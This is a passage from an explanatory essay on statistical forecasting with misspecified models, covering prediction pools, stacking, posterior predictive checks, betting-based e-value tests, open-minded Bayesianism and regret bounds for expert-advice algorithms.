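This is more useful for checking whether a simple description is nearly right than for choosing forecast weights. With the two wrong coins and α = 100, the log-odds are typically around 5.5 after 100 flips, 1.1 after 10,000 and 0.1 after a million. The weights return to one half each, but only because they started there. If the prior weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the weights would return to those values instead, and the forecast would settle at 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which coin had the larger prior weight.

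### Scoring the averaged forecast

All the methods so far average the models' separate losses. Write p_k(x_i) for the probability that model k gave to observation i. Leaving aside the prior, Bayes' rule chooses weights to minimize

Σ_k q_k [ −Σ_i ln p_k(x_i) ].

The alternative is to minimize the loss of the averaged forecast:

−Σ_i ln [ Σ_k q_k p_k(x_i) ].

Moving the average inside the logarithm changes how models are weighted. Under Bayes' rule, a model's weight depends only on its own record. In a combined forecast, a model with a poor record can still be valuable if it gives high probability to outcomes that the other models nearly rule out. Bayes' rule treats the whole sequence as generated by one model, while the combined forecast treats each observation as coming from a newly drawn model.

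A coin chosen at random from the 1/4 and 3/4 coins before each flip behaves exactly like a fair coin, so the combined forecast can be correct although both models are wrong. If q is the weight on the 3/4 coin, the forecast probability of heads is 1/4 + q/2. The log loss is lowest when this equals the observed frequency of heads, f, which gives

q = 2f − 1/2,

cut off at 0 and 1. As f approaches one half, so does q. After 100 flips, q is typically within 0.1 of one half, and after 10,000 flips within 0.01. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the weight on the 3/4 coin approaches 0.7 and the forecast is again correct, whereas Bayes' rule would eventually put nearly all the weight on the 3/4 coin.

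### Pools of real forecasts

Economists call a weighted average of forecast distributions a *linear pool*, and an *optimal pool* if its weights minimize the log loss. Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* shows by example why a pool may include a model that looks much worse than its rival. The better model gives a probability below 0.1% to a range of values that occurs about 5% of the time. The worse model covers that range but puts a quarter of its probability on values that almost never occur.

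Over 100 observations, the better model's expected log loss is 269 and the worse model's is 308. Bayes' rule gives the worse model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The optimal pool gives it a weight of 9%, which lowers the expected loss to 230, compared with 225 for the true distribution.

The best single model may get no weight in the best mixture. Suppose model A gives probability 0.4 to what happens on each of two days, while B gives 0.1 and then 1, and C gives 1 and then 0.1. A has the lowest total loss of the three, but an equal mixture of B and C gives 0.55 on both days, and adding A would lower that probability.

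In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2009) tested pools on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. Six models, each estimated on the previous 1,250 trading days, forecast the distribution of the next day's return for 7,324 days, from December 1976 to December 2005. The best model had a total log loss of 9,317.5 and the runner-up 9,336.6. As Bayesian evidence, that difference would favor the best model by about 200 million to one.

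A pool whose weights were updated daily using only past data had a loss of 9,267.8, compared with 9,264.8 for the best fixed weights in hindsight. The improvement of about 50 over the best single model is more than twice that model's lead over the runner-up, but only 0.007 per day. The hindsight pool used three of the six models. The one with the smallest weight contributed most, since removing it raised the loss by 31, compared with 16 for the one with the largest weight.

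The gains were larger in quarterly forecasts of the US economy. *Prediction with Misspecified Models* used three models to forecast seven series jointly, including output, investment, wages and inflation, one quarter ahead over 179 quarters. The models were a structural model of the kind central banks use (DSGE), a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from recent values of all of them, and a model in which a few hidden factors drive many series (DFM). The table gives the average log loss per quarter. These losses are computed from probability densities, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

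| Period | DSGE | VAR | DFM | Equal weights | Best fixed weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–2010 | 6.19 | 6.29 | 6.11 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 1966–1984 | 7.36 | 8.02 | 7.12 | 6.85 | 6.82 |
| 1985–2007 | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.81 | 4.49 | 4.39 |
| 2008–2010 | 8.92 | 8.95 | 9.06 | 8.66 | 8.65 |

Over the whole period, the equal-weight pool gave the actual outcomes a density about 35% higher, on average, than the best single model did. A different model was best in each subperiod, but Bayesian averaging put essentially all its weight on the DFM from the early 1970s onward, including 1985–2007, when the DFM was the worst of the three.

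Equal weights did almost as well as the best weights because the loss changes little near its minimum. Most of the benefit comes from giving each useful model some weight, and the exact amount matters much less. But equal weighting requires a sensible choice of models. The equal-weight pool in the share-price study had a loss of 9,265.6, but it contained only the three models that had already proved useful.

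### Stacking

Pools use forecasts made before each outcome was known. When the data have no natural order, an analyst could fit each model to all the data and then choose weights on the same data, but this would favor complicated models that had fitted the noise. *Stacking* avoids the problem by fitting each model to all the observations except one, scoring its forecast of the one left out, and repeating this for every observation. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights that maximize

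(1/n) Σ_i ln [ Σ_k q_k p_k(x_i given all the other observations) ].

In one simulation, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models have the same variance, and their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With enough data, Bayesian averaging puts nearly all the weight on the model with mean 3, while stacking combines several models. Over 500 repetitions, with 200 test observations, stacking had a better average log score than Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples.

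Yao and colleagues also added copies of the model with mean 4, using samples of 15 observations. Each copy had its own prior weight, so Bayesian averaging put more weight on a mean of 4 and its forecasts got worse. Stacking's forecasts did not change, because the copies made no new mixtures possible.

Stacking is also less sensitive to vague priors on a model's parameters. If a parameter's estimate lies between −1 and 1, widening the prior's scale from 10 to 100 barely changes the fitted model. But it cuts the probability the model assigned to the data in advance, and therefore the model's posterior odds, by a factor of about ten.

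The choice of score still matters. An older form of stacking minimizes the squared error of the average prediction. In the example with eight means, all weights that give an average of 3.4 do equally well by that measure. One such set of weights mixes only the models with means 1 and 8, and this mixture gives very little probability to values near 3.4.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

Stacking chooses weights for a list of models that have already been fitted. McLatchie and colleagues apply the same idea to all the parameter values within a model. Their *predictively oriented posterior* is the distribution Q over parameter values that minimizes

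(λ/n) Σ_i S(P_Q, x_i) + KL(Q‖prior).

Here P_Q is the forecast from averaging the model over Q, S is the chosen loss, and λ sets the weight of the data. A Gibbs posterior has the same form except that it averages S over the individual parameter values. With the two coins and log loss, both weights again approach one half, provided λ grows with the sample so that the prior's influence fades.

The method can also repair the normal model whose variance is fixed at 1. If the true variance is 4, no single mean gives a correct forecast. But if Q spreads the means over a normal distribution with variance 3, the averaged forecast has a variance of 3 + 1 = 4 and is exactly right. As the data accumulate, Q approaches this spread instead of narrowing to a point. The spread makes up for variation that the model leaves out, rather than reflecting uncertainty about the true mean.

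If the true variance is less than 1, averaging cannot help, because every mixture of these models has a variance of at least 1. McLatchie and colleagues call misspecification *trivial* when no mixture beats the best single model. They prove that when some mixture does beat it, their method eventually forecasts better than the corresponding Gibbs posterior, provided the data are independent and some technical conditions hold. In the standard case, their method's expected shortfall against the best mixture shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/√n. If a single model is true, the two methods perform almost equally well.

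In one test on real data, McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at different wavelengths, using a regression with 21 parameters. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the model could not reproduce. In tenfold cross-validation, the standard Bayesian intervals were overconfident at nominal levels above 90%. The predictively oriented method's intervals had much better coverage, and its log loss was lower.

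A posterior that stays spread out may also hint at what a model is missing. A model relating success to distance, fitted to data on 5,988 golf putts, gave a posterior with two separate peaks for the effect of distance. McLatchie and colleagues suggest there may be two groups of golfers. The peaks alone don't establish this, because a model with the wrong curve for distance might also forecast better as a mixture.

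### The costs of combining

Bayes' rule updates the models' weights using only the current weights and the newest observation. The weights in a combined forecast generally can't be updated this simply, because an observation's effect on one model's weight depends on how well the other models predicted it. The forecaster has to keep the old scores and solve for the weights again. This is fast for a short list of models. Geweke and Amisano found the best weights for the six share-price models over 7,324 days in 0.22 seconds. Predictively oriented posteriors are much harder to compute. McLatchie and colleagues describe simple implementations as infeasible for high-dimensional problems, and the sampling method needs careful tuning.

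Fitting weights also takes data. Four flips of a fair coin have a one in eight chance of all matching, and stacking then puts all its weight on one of the two coins. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of forecast accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter, which made the stacking weights unstable.

The weights are useful only if the models' past performance predicts their future performance. On the sequence of doubling blocks of heads and tails, stacking the 1/4 and 3/4 coins soon gives the running frequency of heads, so it fails in the same way as Laplace's rule. In the share-price study, the best weights were still drifting near the end of the 29 years, although this made the pool's forecasts only slightly worse.

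A forecaster may be able to adjust for a model's errors if they are related to a measurable condition. *Better the Devil You Know* (2021) describes a method that re-estimates a wrong model locally, using a variable correlated with its misspecification. This improved forecasts of market volatility, financial risk and interest rates. The method depends on finding a suitable variable. Sequences with no stable pattern require different guarantees.

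Finally, combining models cannot supply what every mixture of them lacks. If heads and tails alternate, the best mixture of the two coins still forecasts a one-half chance of heads on every toss. If the probability of heads is 0.9, stacking puts all its weight on the 3/4 coin, just as Bayes' rule does. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a related warning from Yao and colleagues. If an outcome is the sum of two effects and each model includes only one of them, a mixture describes a world in which one effect or the other operates each time, rather than both together.

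Geweke and Amisano measure how much worse a pool of models can forecast than the true model. In their example, each observation is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 1 if the previous observation was positive and −1 if it was negative. The two models in the pool both treat the observations as independent and estimate the variance, but one requires a mean of at least 1 and the other a mean of at most −1.

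In Geweke and Amisano's example, either model alone has an expected log loss of 1.974 per observation, and an equal pool has 1.866. Fitting the two models jointly as a mixture reduces the loss to 1.756. A model fitted separately has to fit all the data, which gives an estimated variance of 3, but in a joint fit each model can fit part of the data with the correct variance of 1. Even with unlimited data, no combination of the two can match the true model's loss of 1.419, because neither uses the previous observation. Joint fitting is also not always better in practice. In Yao and colleagues' simulations with 4 to 50 observations, it forecast worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long.

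## How can a forecaster notice that its models fail, and add new ones?

A posterior only ranks models against one another, so a model that holds nearly all the weight may still be a bad one.

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection with precautions and a 20% chance without them, and she starts with equal weights on the two hypotheses. She checks five dishes, and all five test positive. This result had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ with precautions and 0.00032 without, so Bayes' rule makes her more than 99.9999% sure that the restaurant takes none. But five positives were very unlikely under either hypothesis, so a sensible inspector would start to wonder whether her test strips are faulty.

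The only sign of trouble is the probability her mixture gave the data, about 0.00016, and this number is lost when Bayes' rule rescales the weights. She also needs to know how well a correct model would have done, because even a correct model can give the data a low probability. For example, any particular run of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million.

### Comparing the data with simulations

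One way to find out is to simulate. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend *posterior predictive checks*:

1. Draw a model from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
2. Compute a summary of the simulated data, chosen to reveal an error that would matter.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of simulations with a larger value than the real data is the *posterior predictive p-value*, and a very small share means that the fitted model rarely produces data like these.

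Suppose a forecaster using Laplace's rule sees 100 flips that strictly alternate. Its posterior is concentrated near a bias of one half. Sequences simulated from that posterior usually switch between heads and tails 39 to 59 times, but the real sequence switches 99 times, so the model is clearly wrong. Comparing the number of heads instead would have shown nothing unusual, because the posterior settles around the observed frequency of heads and the simulations therefore match it almost automatically.

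Statisticians disagree about whether this reuse of the data makes the checks too weak, and some have proposed alternatives. Gelman and Shalizi reply that all sides agree on the main point, that such checks can reject a model without comparing it with a specific rival. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*, also argues that one of the proposed alternatives itself approximates a posterior predictive check.

Gelman and Shalizi check a model to learn how it fails, since with enough data they could reject any model in social science. They modeled how income affects voting in each US state, assuming that the effect was the same everywhere. Graphs of the fitted curves against survey averages showed that the effect differed between states. When they let it vary in the model, they found a much larger gap in voting between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.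 Computing posterior probabilities would not have led them to the better model, because it was not yet among the models they were considering.

### Betting against the forecaster

A forecaster that runs an ordinary 5% significance test on its models after every observation will eventually reject even a true model. Such repeated checking is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The paper describes a kind of test that allows continual checking. In this test, a *gambler* bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds.

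The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and divides all of it among the possible outcomes before each observation. If the forecaster gave the actual outcome probability p, the stake on that outcome pays back 1/p times its size. A gambler who divides the capital according to a rival forecast, with probability q for that outcome, therefore multiplies it by q/p. After any number of rounds,

capital = (gambler's probability for the data) / (forecaster's probability for the data).

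The logarithm of the capital is the forecaster's total log loss minus the gambler's.

Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of heads at 1/4, the coin is fair, and the gambler bets at 1/2. Each head doubles the capital and each tail reduces it by a third. The logarithm of the capital grows on average by

½ ln 2 + ½ ln(2/3) = 0.144

per flip, which is the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) credits this interpretation of KL divergence to a 1956 report by J. L. Kelly. At the average rate, the capital grows a hundredfold in ln 100 / 0.144, or about 32 flips. Individual runs vary a lot. After 32 flips, the capital is about 100 if 16 were heads, 8,100 if 20 were, and only 1.2 if 12 were.

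If the forecast of 1/4 were correct, the expected multiplier would be ¼ × 2 + ¾ × ⅔ = 1, so the gambler would expect no profit. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a gambler gets rich by luck. If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once the capital reaches 100. The expected capital at any later time is still 1, but it is also at least 100 times the probability that the gambler has already stopped, so that probability is at most 1%, however long the game lasts.

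The bound somewhat overstates the chance of a false alarm. In the coin example, the capital can pass 100 only by doubling, so it lands between 100 and 200, and the true chance of a false alarm is between 0.5% and 1%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who fixes the maximum number of observations in advance can use a lower threshold, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that number.

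Statisticians call a non-negative quantity an *e-value* if its expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis they are testing. The gambler's capital is an e-value whenever the gambler chooses to stop. An ordinary p-value, by contrast, is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

The test works only if the gambler bets well. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a coin lands heads 55% of the time, but the gambler bets as if the figure were 80%. Against a forecast of 50%, this gambler's capital typically shrinks by about 14% per flip, even though the forecast is wrong. Betting as if the figure were 55% would make money, but a hundredfold gain would take about 920 flips.

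A gambler who doesn't know how the forecaster is wrong can split the starting capital among many strategies. If a strategy receives a fraction w of the capital, the dominance inequality guarantees the gambler at least w times what that strategy would have earned with all of it. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) uses such a mixture of strategies to check models of physical systems, with each strategy betting on a different pattern in the errors.

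### Testing every model at once

A gambler can also test a whole hypothesis class. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes the method, which is to play a separate game against each model and count only the smallest of the resulting capitals. Take the fair coin again, with 1/4 and 3/4 as the only hypotheses, and suppose that 55 of the first 100 flips are heads. The posterior odds favor the 3/4 coin by 59,000 to 1, even though the data nearly rule it out. A gambler betting at 1/2 has multiplied the capital about 7,300 times against the 3/4 coin, and far more against the 1/4 coin.

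*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) applies betting to models that give a range of probabilities at each step, which are one kind of incomplete model. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 for every probability in the range. In the paper's example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and the model gives each move a chance of success between 65% and 85%. A bet that pays 1.1 if a move to the right succeeds and 0.4 if it fails is fair, because its expected payoff is at most 0.995.

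Suppose that an unmodeled wind raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. The bet then gains a factor of 100 in about 100 moves to the right. But if the agent moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed overall, as the model allows, so a monitor that records only successes and failures will miss the wind. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these models and any monitor with a bounded false-alarm rate, some betting monitor with the same bound raises the alarm at least as early on every sequence, but the forecaster must still choose what to monitor.

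A successful gambler also provides a better forecast, which the forecaster can add to its class. (A forecaster can also choose its probabilities so that no gambler on a given list gets rich.) A predictive check doesn't provide a better forecast, so someone still has to think of a model that explains the failure.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Suppose the inspector now thinks of a third hypothesis, that contaminated strips make every test positive. Standard Bayesian updating cannot add it, because her two original hypotheses already share all the probability. The new one therefore starts at zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

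She could have reserved some weight from the start for a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the above", an idea the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed in 1970. But to update that weight, she needs the probability of five positive tests if the catch-all is true. This is an average over all the hypotheses nobody has formulated, weighted by their plausibility, and she has no way to calculate it.

The catch-all's posterior weight depends heavily on the missing number, the probability it gives to five positives. Suppose she gives the catch-all a prior weight of 1%. Its posterior weight is 98% if it made five positives certain, 66% if it modeled each test as a fair coin flip, and below 0.01% if it gave five positives a probability of one in a million. Gelman and Shalizi likewise warn that adding a catch-all generally has substantial effects on the posterior.

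Shimony proposed giving the catch-all no numerical weight. Wesley Salmon suggested comparing explicit hypotheses only with each other, since the catch-all cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking part of its probability, but worried that too little would be left for later theories.

### What happens to the old probabilities

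Wenmackers and Romeijn develop these ideas into what they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. The versions differ in how they treat the catch-all:

- The *vocal* version represents the catch-all's prior weight and its probability for the data by symbols without values. A new hypothesis takes part of the catch-all's prior weight. The posterior probabilities then contain unknowns, but the ratios between explicit hypotheses do not.
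- The *silent* version leaves the catch-all out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the current list. A new hypothesis receives any posterior weight p, and the old posterior weights are all multiplied by 1 − p.
- The *hybrid* version, which Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer, is silent until a new hypothesis arrives. The forecaster then gives it a prior weight, as if it had been there from the beginning, and recomputes the posterior from all the data.

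If the inspector uses the hybrid version with equal prior weights, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as a kitchen without precautions. The probability of such a kitchen falls from nearly 1 to about 0.0003, but remains 3.2 million times that of a kitchen with precautions. All three versions preserve the ratios between old hypotheses. The drawback, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept in order to leave room for new theories, is that the forecaster never has an unconditional probability for anything.

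*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) derives a similar rule for people who discover new possible outcomes. One of its examples is Columbus, who could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding an unknown continent. Suppose he gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then learned of the fourth and gave it 0.2. The rule multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8, which gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08.

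The rule follows from assumptions about choice, mainly that becoming aware of new possibilities should not change a person's preference between two options that differ only in what happens in the old ones. If a discovery divides an old possibility into several finer ones, the total probabilities of the old possibilities keep their ratios.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new outcome gets. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine the prior either. Keeping the ratios fixed is a more serious limitation, because a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. For example, discovering a continent in the way should make reaching India less likely relative to turning back. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe, and so assign a probability to such discoveries in advance.

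### Counting old data twice

The hybrid version gives credit to a new hypothesis for data that its inventor had already seen. The inspector thought of contaminated strips because of the five positives, and then used the same five positives to make the idea almost certain. Critics object that this counts the evidence twice, once in proposing the hypothesis and choosing its prior weight, and again in updating.

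Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that she can base the prior weight on other information, such as how often strips of this brand are contaminated. If that figure is one in a thousand, the five positives raise the probability of contamination to about 86%, and she has counted them only once. Refusing to use old data would also conflict with scientific practice. Physicists took the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as strong support for Einstein's theory of gravity, although astronomers had discovered it more than fifty years earlier.

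The objection is more serious when new hypotheses keep coming. After 20 flips of a fair coin, anyone can write down a hypothesis that assigns those exact flips probability one. It needs a prior weight of only about one millionth of the true hypothesis's to have the same posterior weight. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, asked whether a forecaster that adds hypotheses along the way still converges to the truth if someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis. It does if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because it is then an ordinary mixture forecaster with the truth in its class.

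The hybrid version can fail if new hypotheses never stop arriving. Suppose the true hypothesis, a fair coin, is already on the list, and each new hypothesis fits all the past flips perfectly but makes a biased forecast of the next one. Each new hypothesis gets half the prior weight of the previous one, so the catch-all's reserve never runs out. But each additional flip also halves the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the data. If the wait between new hypotheses grows by one flip each time, every new hypothesis can have most of the weight when it arrives, and the forecasts never settle at one half.

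The dominance inequality does not prevent this, because it applies only to a forecaster that has all its hypotheses from the start. The new hypotheses would have lowered that forecaster's log loss on the past flips. The hybrid forecaster gives them credit for their forecasts of those flips, even though it never used those forecasts.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the forecaster did. Old data then neither help nor hurt it, and it enters with a weight that depends only on its prior. Suppose a hypothesis enters with weight p, and later ones enter with weights p₁, p₂ and so on. Each later arrival multiplies the existing weights by one minus its own. From the time the hypothesis enters, the forecaster's total log loss therefore exceeds that hypothesis's by at most

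ln(1/p) + ln(1/(1−p₁)) + ln(1/(1−p₂)) + …

The limited reserve keeps this sum finite. For example, if the hypothesis enters at 10% and later ones at 5%, 2.5% and so on, the sum is below 2.5. If the hypothesis is true, the forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The bound on log loss holds even if the hypothesis is false.

This protection would make the inspector slower to accept the contamination hypothesis. If contaminated strips entered with a weight of one third, she would still think a kitchen without precautions about twice as likely, despite the five positives. Each further positive test would multiply the odds in favor of contamination by five, so she would need several more to be confident. This is a sensible precaution for a long series of hypotheses that people have fitted to the data, but it wastes good evidence for a single hypothesis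 with a prior based on independent information. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that forecasters would normally look for new hypotheses only when the current ones fit badly, but leave open how a rule for when to admit new hypotheses would affect convergence.

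## What can be promised when nothing is assumed about the data?

A forecaster that is still looking for better models must use the ones it has in the meantime. *Prediction with expert advice* is the theory of what such a forecaster can guarantee for any data. The theory treats each model as an *expert* that issues a forecast every round. Only the forecasts matter, so an expert could also be a person or a program that nobody understands. The forecaster's total loss is compared with that of the expert that did best in hindsight.

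For log loss, the dominance inequality bounds the mixture's regret on every sequence. If each of N experts starts with a weight of 1/N, the regret against the best expert is at most ln N. With 16 experts this is 2.8 nats, however long the series is.

Other loss functions may need a different algorithm and have a weaker guarantee. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and is scored by the absolute difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The loss is between 0 and 1, so a single bad forecast adds at most 1 to the total, but it also gives less evidence about which experts to drop.

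### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm for losses between 0 and 1 is *exponential weights*, also called Hedge. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces it to Vovk in 1990 and Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. On each round, forecast with the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.
3. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a learning rate.

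These are the weights of a Gibbs posterior with a uniform prior. If η = √(8 ln N / T), where T is the number of rounds, the regret against the best expert is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N. A is the experts' average loss under the current weights, summed over all rounds, and B is the best expert's total loss.

1. Each round multiplies W by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, says that this factor is at most exp(−η × average loss + η²/8). After T rounds, W is therefore at most N exp(−ηA + η²T/8).
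2. W is also at least the best expert's own weight, exp(−ηB).
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal, and their sum is √(T ln N / 2).
4. For absolute error, and for any other loss that is convex in the forecast, the loss of an averaged forecast is at most the average of the losses. The forecaster's total loss is therefore at most A.

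With 16 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.15 and the bound is about 37 units of loss, or 0.037 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound rises to 372, but the bound per round falls to 0.0037. Under log loss, the bound does not grow with the number of rounds because, with η = 1, exp(−loss) is the probability that an expert gave to the outcome. Each round then reduces ln W by exactly the forecaster's loss, so the proof needs no η²/8 term.

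For absolute error, no algorithm can avoid regret of order √T. Suppose the data are 1,000 fair coin flips, and one expert always forecasts heads while the other always forecasts tails. Every forecaster has an expected loss of 500, but the luckier expert's loss is on average 12.6 lower. The upper bound on regret for two experts is 18.6.

*Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) gives a regret bound for binary predictions that is smaller when the best expert makes fewer mistakes. If one of 16 experts makes at most 10 mistakes, a suitable learning rate keeps the expected regret against the best expert below about 10, however long the series. A forecaster that doesn't know T in advance can restart the algorithm each time the number of rounds doubles, which multiplies the √T bound by a constant.

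### Experts for part of the time

Some experts are useful only in certain conditions. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) considers experts that specialize in, for example, winter or public holidays. These *sleeping experts* forecast only on some rounds, and the forecaster's regret against each expert counts only the rounds on which it forecasts.

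One algorithm averages the awake experts' forecasts and multiplies their weights by exp(−η × loss) as before. It then rescales those weights to restore their previous sum and leaves the sleeping experts' weights unchanged. Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule for new hypotheses has a similar effect, because it treats a new hypothesis as having done exactly as well as the forecaster until the hypothesis arrived. The bound is again √(T ln N / 2).

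For log loss with η = 1, the same algorithm has a regret of at most ln N against each expert over the rounds when that expert is awake. In the earlier example, every odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. If one of 16 experts is awake only at odd positions and forecasts the repetition with certainty, the forecaster's total log loss at those positions never exceeds 2.8. Kosoy points out that sleeping experts handle this kind of rule only for forecasts of the next observation. They also don't cover an expert that predicts only that the next number will be odd, without assigning probabilities to particular odd numbers.

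The bound for bounded losses may be uninformative for an expert that is rarely awake. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds the bound is 118, but the regret against an expert that is awake for 100 rounds cannot exceed 100. The bound for a variant by Blum and Mansour grows instead with the square root of the number of rounds in which the expert is awake. Devaine and colleagues found that this variant performed the same in practice as a simpler form of exponential weights. On electricity data from Slovakia and France, combining specialized experts reduced the mean squared error and made the forecasts less prone to occasional large errors.

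When different experts are best at different times, a forecaster can use *fixed share*, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998. After each update, the algorithm takes a small fraction α of every expert's weight and divides it equally among all the experts. An expert with a bad record therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly. The forecaster is now compared with the best sequence of experts that has a limited number of switches. Fixed share has the same effect as running exponential weights over all such sequences, without listing them.

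Laplace's rule lost 654 over the 1,023 flips in the earlier sequence of doubling blocks of heads and tails. If one expert always gives heads a probability of 99% and the other always gives tails 99%, a plain mixture of the two loses about 1,578 on the same sequence, while fixed share with α = 0.01 loses at most 64. About 10 of this is the loss from switching to the right expert at the start of every block, and the rest arises because the times of the nine switches aren't known in advance.

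The forecaster can also compete with the best fixed weighted average of the experts, the benchmark that stacking aims for. It does this by updating the weights using a linear approximation to the loss around its current forecast. If the loss is convex and its slope is bounded, the regret against this benchmark still grows no faster than √(T ln N).

### Realizable and agnostic learning

A bound that depends on ln N is useless for an infinite class. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz studied a problem in which the learner sees an item each round, such as the day's barometer readings, and guesses its yes-or-no label. They replaced ln N with a measure that Littlestone introduced in 1988 for the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in the class gives every label correctly.

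The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the largest number d for which someone can ask d yes-or-no questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, such that every possible series of answers agrees with some hypothesis. An adversary can therefore force d mistakes by declaring each of the learner's guesses wrong. Littlestone's algorithm makes at most d mistakes. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the data so far, groups them by their answer to the new question, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. Each mistake reduces the dimension of the remaining hypotheses by at least one.

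In the *agnostic* case, the labels can be anything, and the benchmark is the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. Cover noted in 1965 that no learner can succeed if the labels may depend on its guesses. Suppose the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", and each label is the opposite of the learner's guess. The learner is wrong on every round, but one of the two hypotheses is wrong on at most half of them. The usual solution is to have the learner guess at random, with probabilities from exponential weights, and to require that each label be fixed before the guess is revealed.

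Under this condition, Ben-David and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable regret is between √(dT/8) and about √(dT ln T / 2). For the upper bound, they built a finite set of experts that includes, for every hypothesis in the class, one that makes exactly the same predictions. Each expert runs Littlestone's algorithm but reverses its answer on a fixed list of at most d rounds. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) later proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the lowest achievable regret is √(dT) up to a constant factor.

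The difference between the two cases is large. With 16 hypotheses that cover every combination of answers to four questions (d = 4), a learner makes at most 4 mistakes over 1,000 rounds in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, its worst-case regret against the best hypothesis over the same number of rounds is at least 22, and exponential weights keep it below 38.

Random noise alone does much less harm. If one of the 16 hypotheses is correct but each label independently has up to a 25% chance of being wrong, the learner disagrees with the correct hypothesis on at most 21 rounds on average, however many rounds there are.

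Some very simple classes are unlearnable when the items are arbitrary. Suppose the label is "yes" for numbers up to some unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and "no" above it. An adversary can keep asking about the middle of the interval where the threshold could still lie and declaring the guess wrong, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, use this example to show how much a modest assumption can help, because the problem is easy if the items are independent draws from one distribution.

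### Log loss without a true model

Feder and Polyanskiy asked how much of the extra regret from allowing arbitrary data remains if the data are independent draws from one distribution that may lie outside the hypothesis class. Their main example is a forecaster whose hypotheses are normal distributions with variance 1 and an unknown mean. If the possible means form an interval of length 10, the lowest achievable worst-case regret against the best mean after 1,000 observations is about 4.3 nats when one of the hypotheses is true and about 4.8 nats for arbitrary sequences. In d dimensions, the difference approaches d/2 nats.

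For independent draws from any distribution, the worst-case regret is asymptotically the same as if one of the hypotheses were true. Feder and Polyanskiy explain that a source far from the class also raises the benchmark's loss, so the sources that cause the most regret are usually very close to the class. Neither the usual Bayesian mixture nor the best forecaster for arbitrary sequences achieves this lower regret, because a source can occasionally produce extreme values that the forecaster has to guard against.

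These results concern forecasters that average over the class. Grünwald and de Rooij showed in 2005 that always forecasting with the single best-fitting member can be much worse. If the hypotheses have variance 1 but the true variance is 4, the regret of this method against the best mean grows as 2 ln n, or about 14 nats after 1,000 observations. The regret from averaging over the class grows as ½ ln n, or about 3.5 nats, because averaging over the uncertain mean makes the forecast slightly wider.

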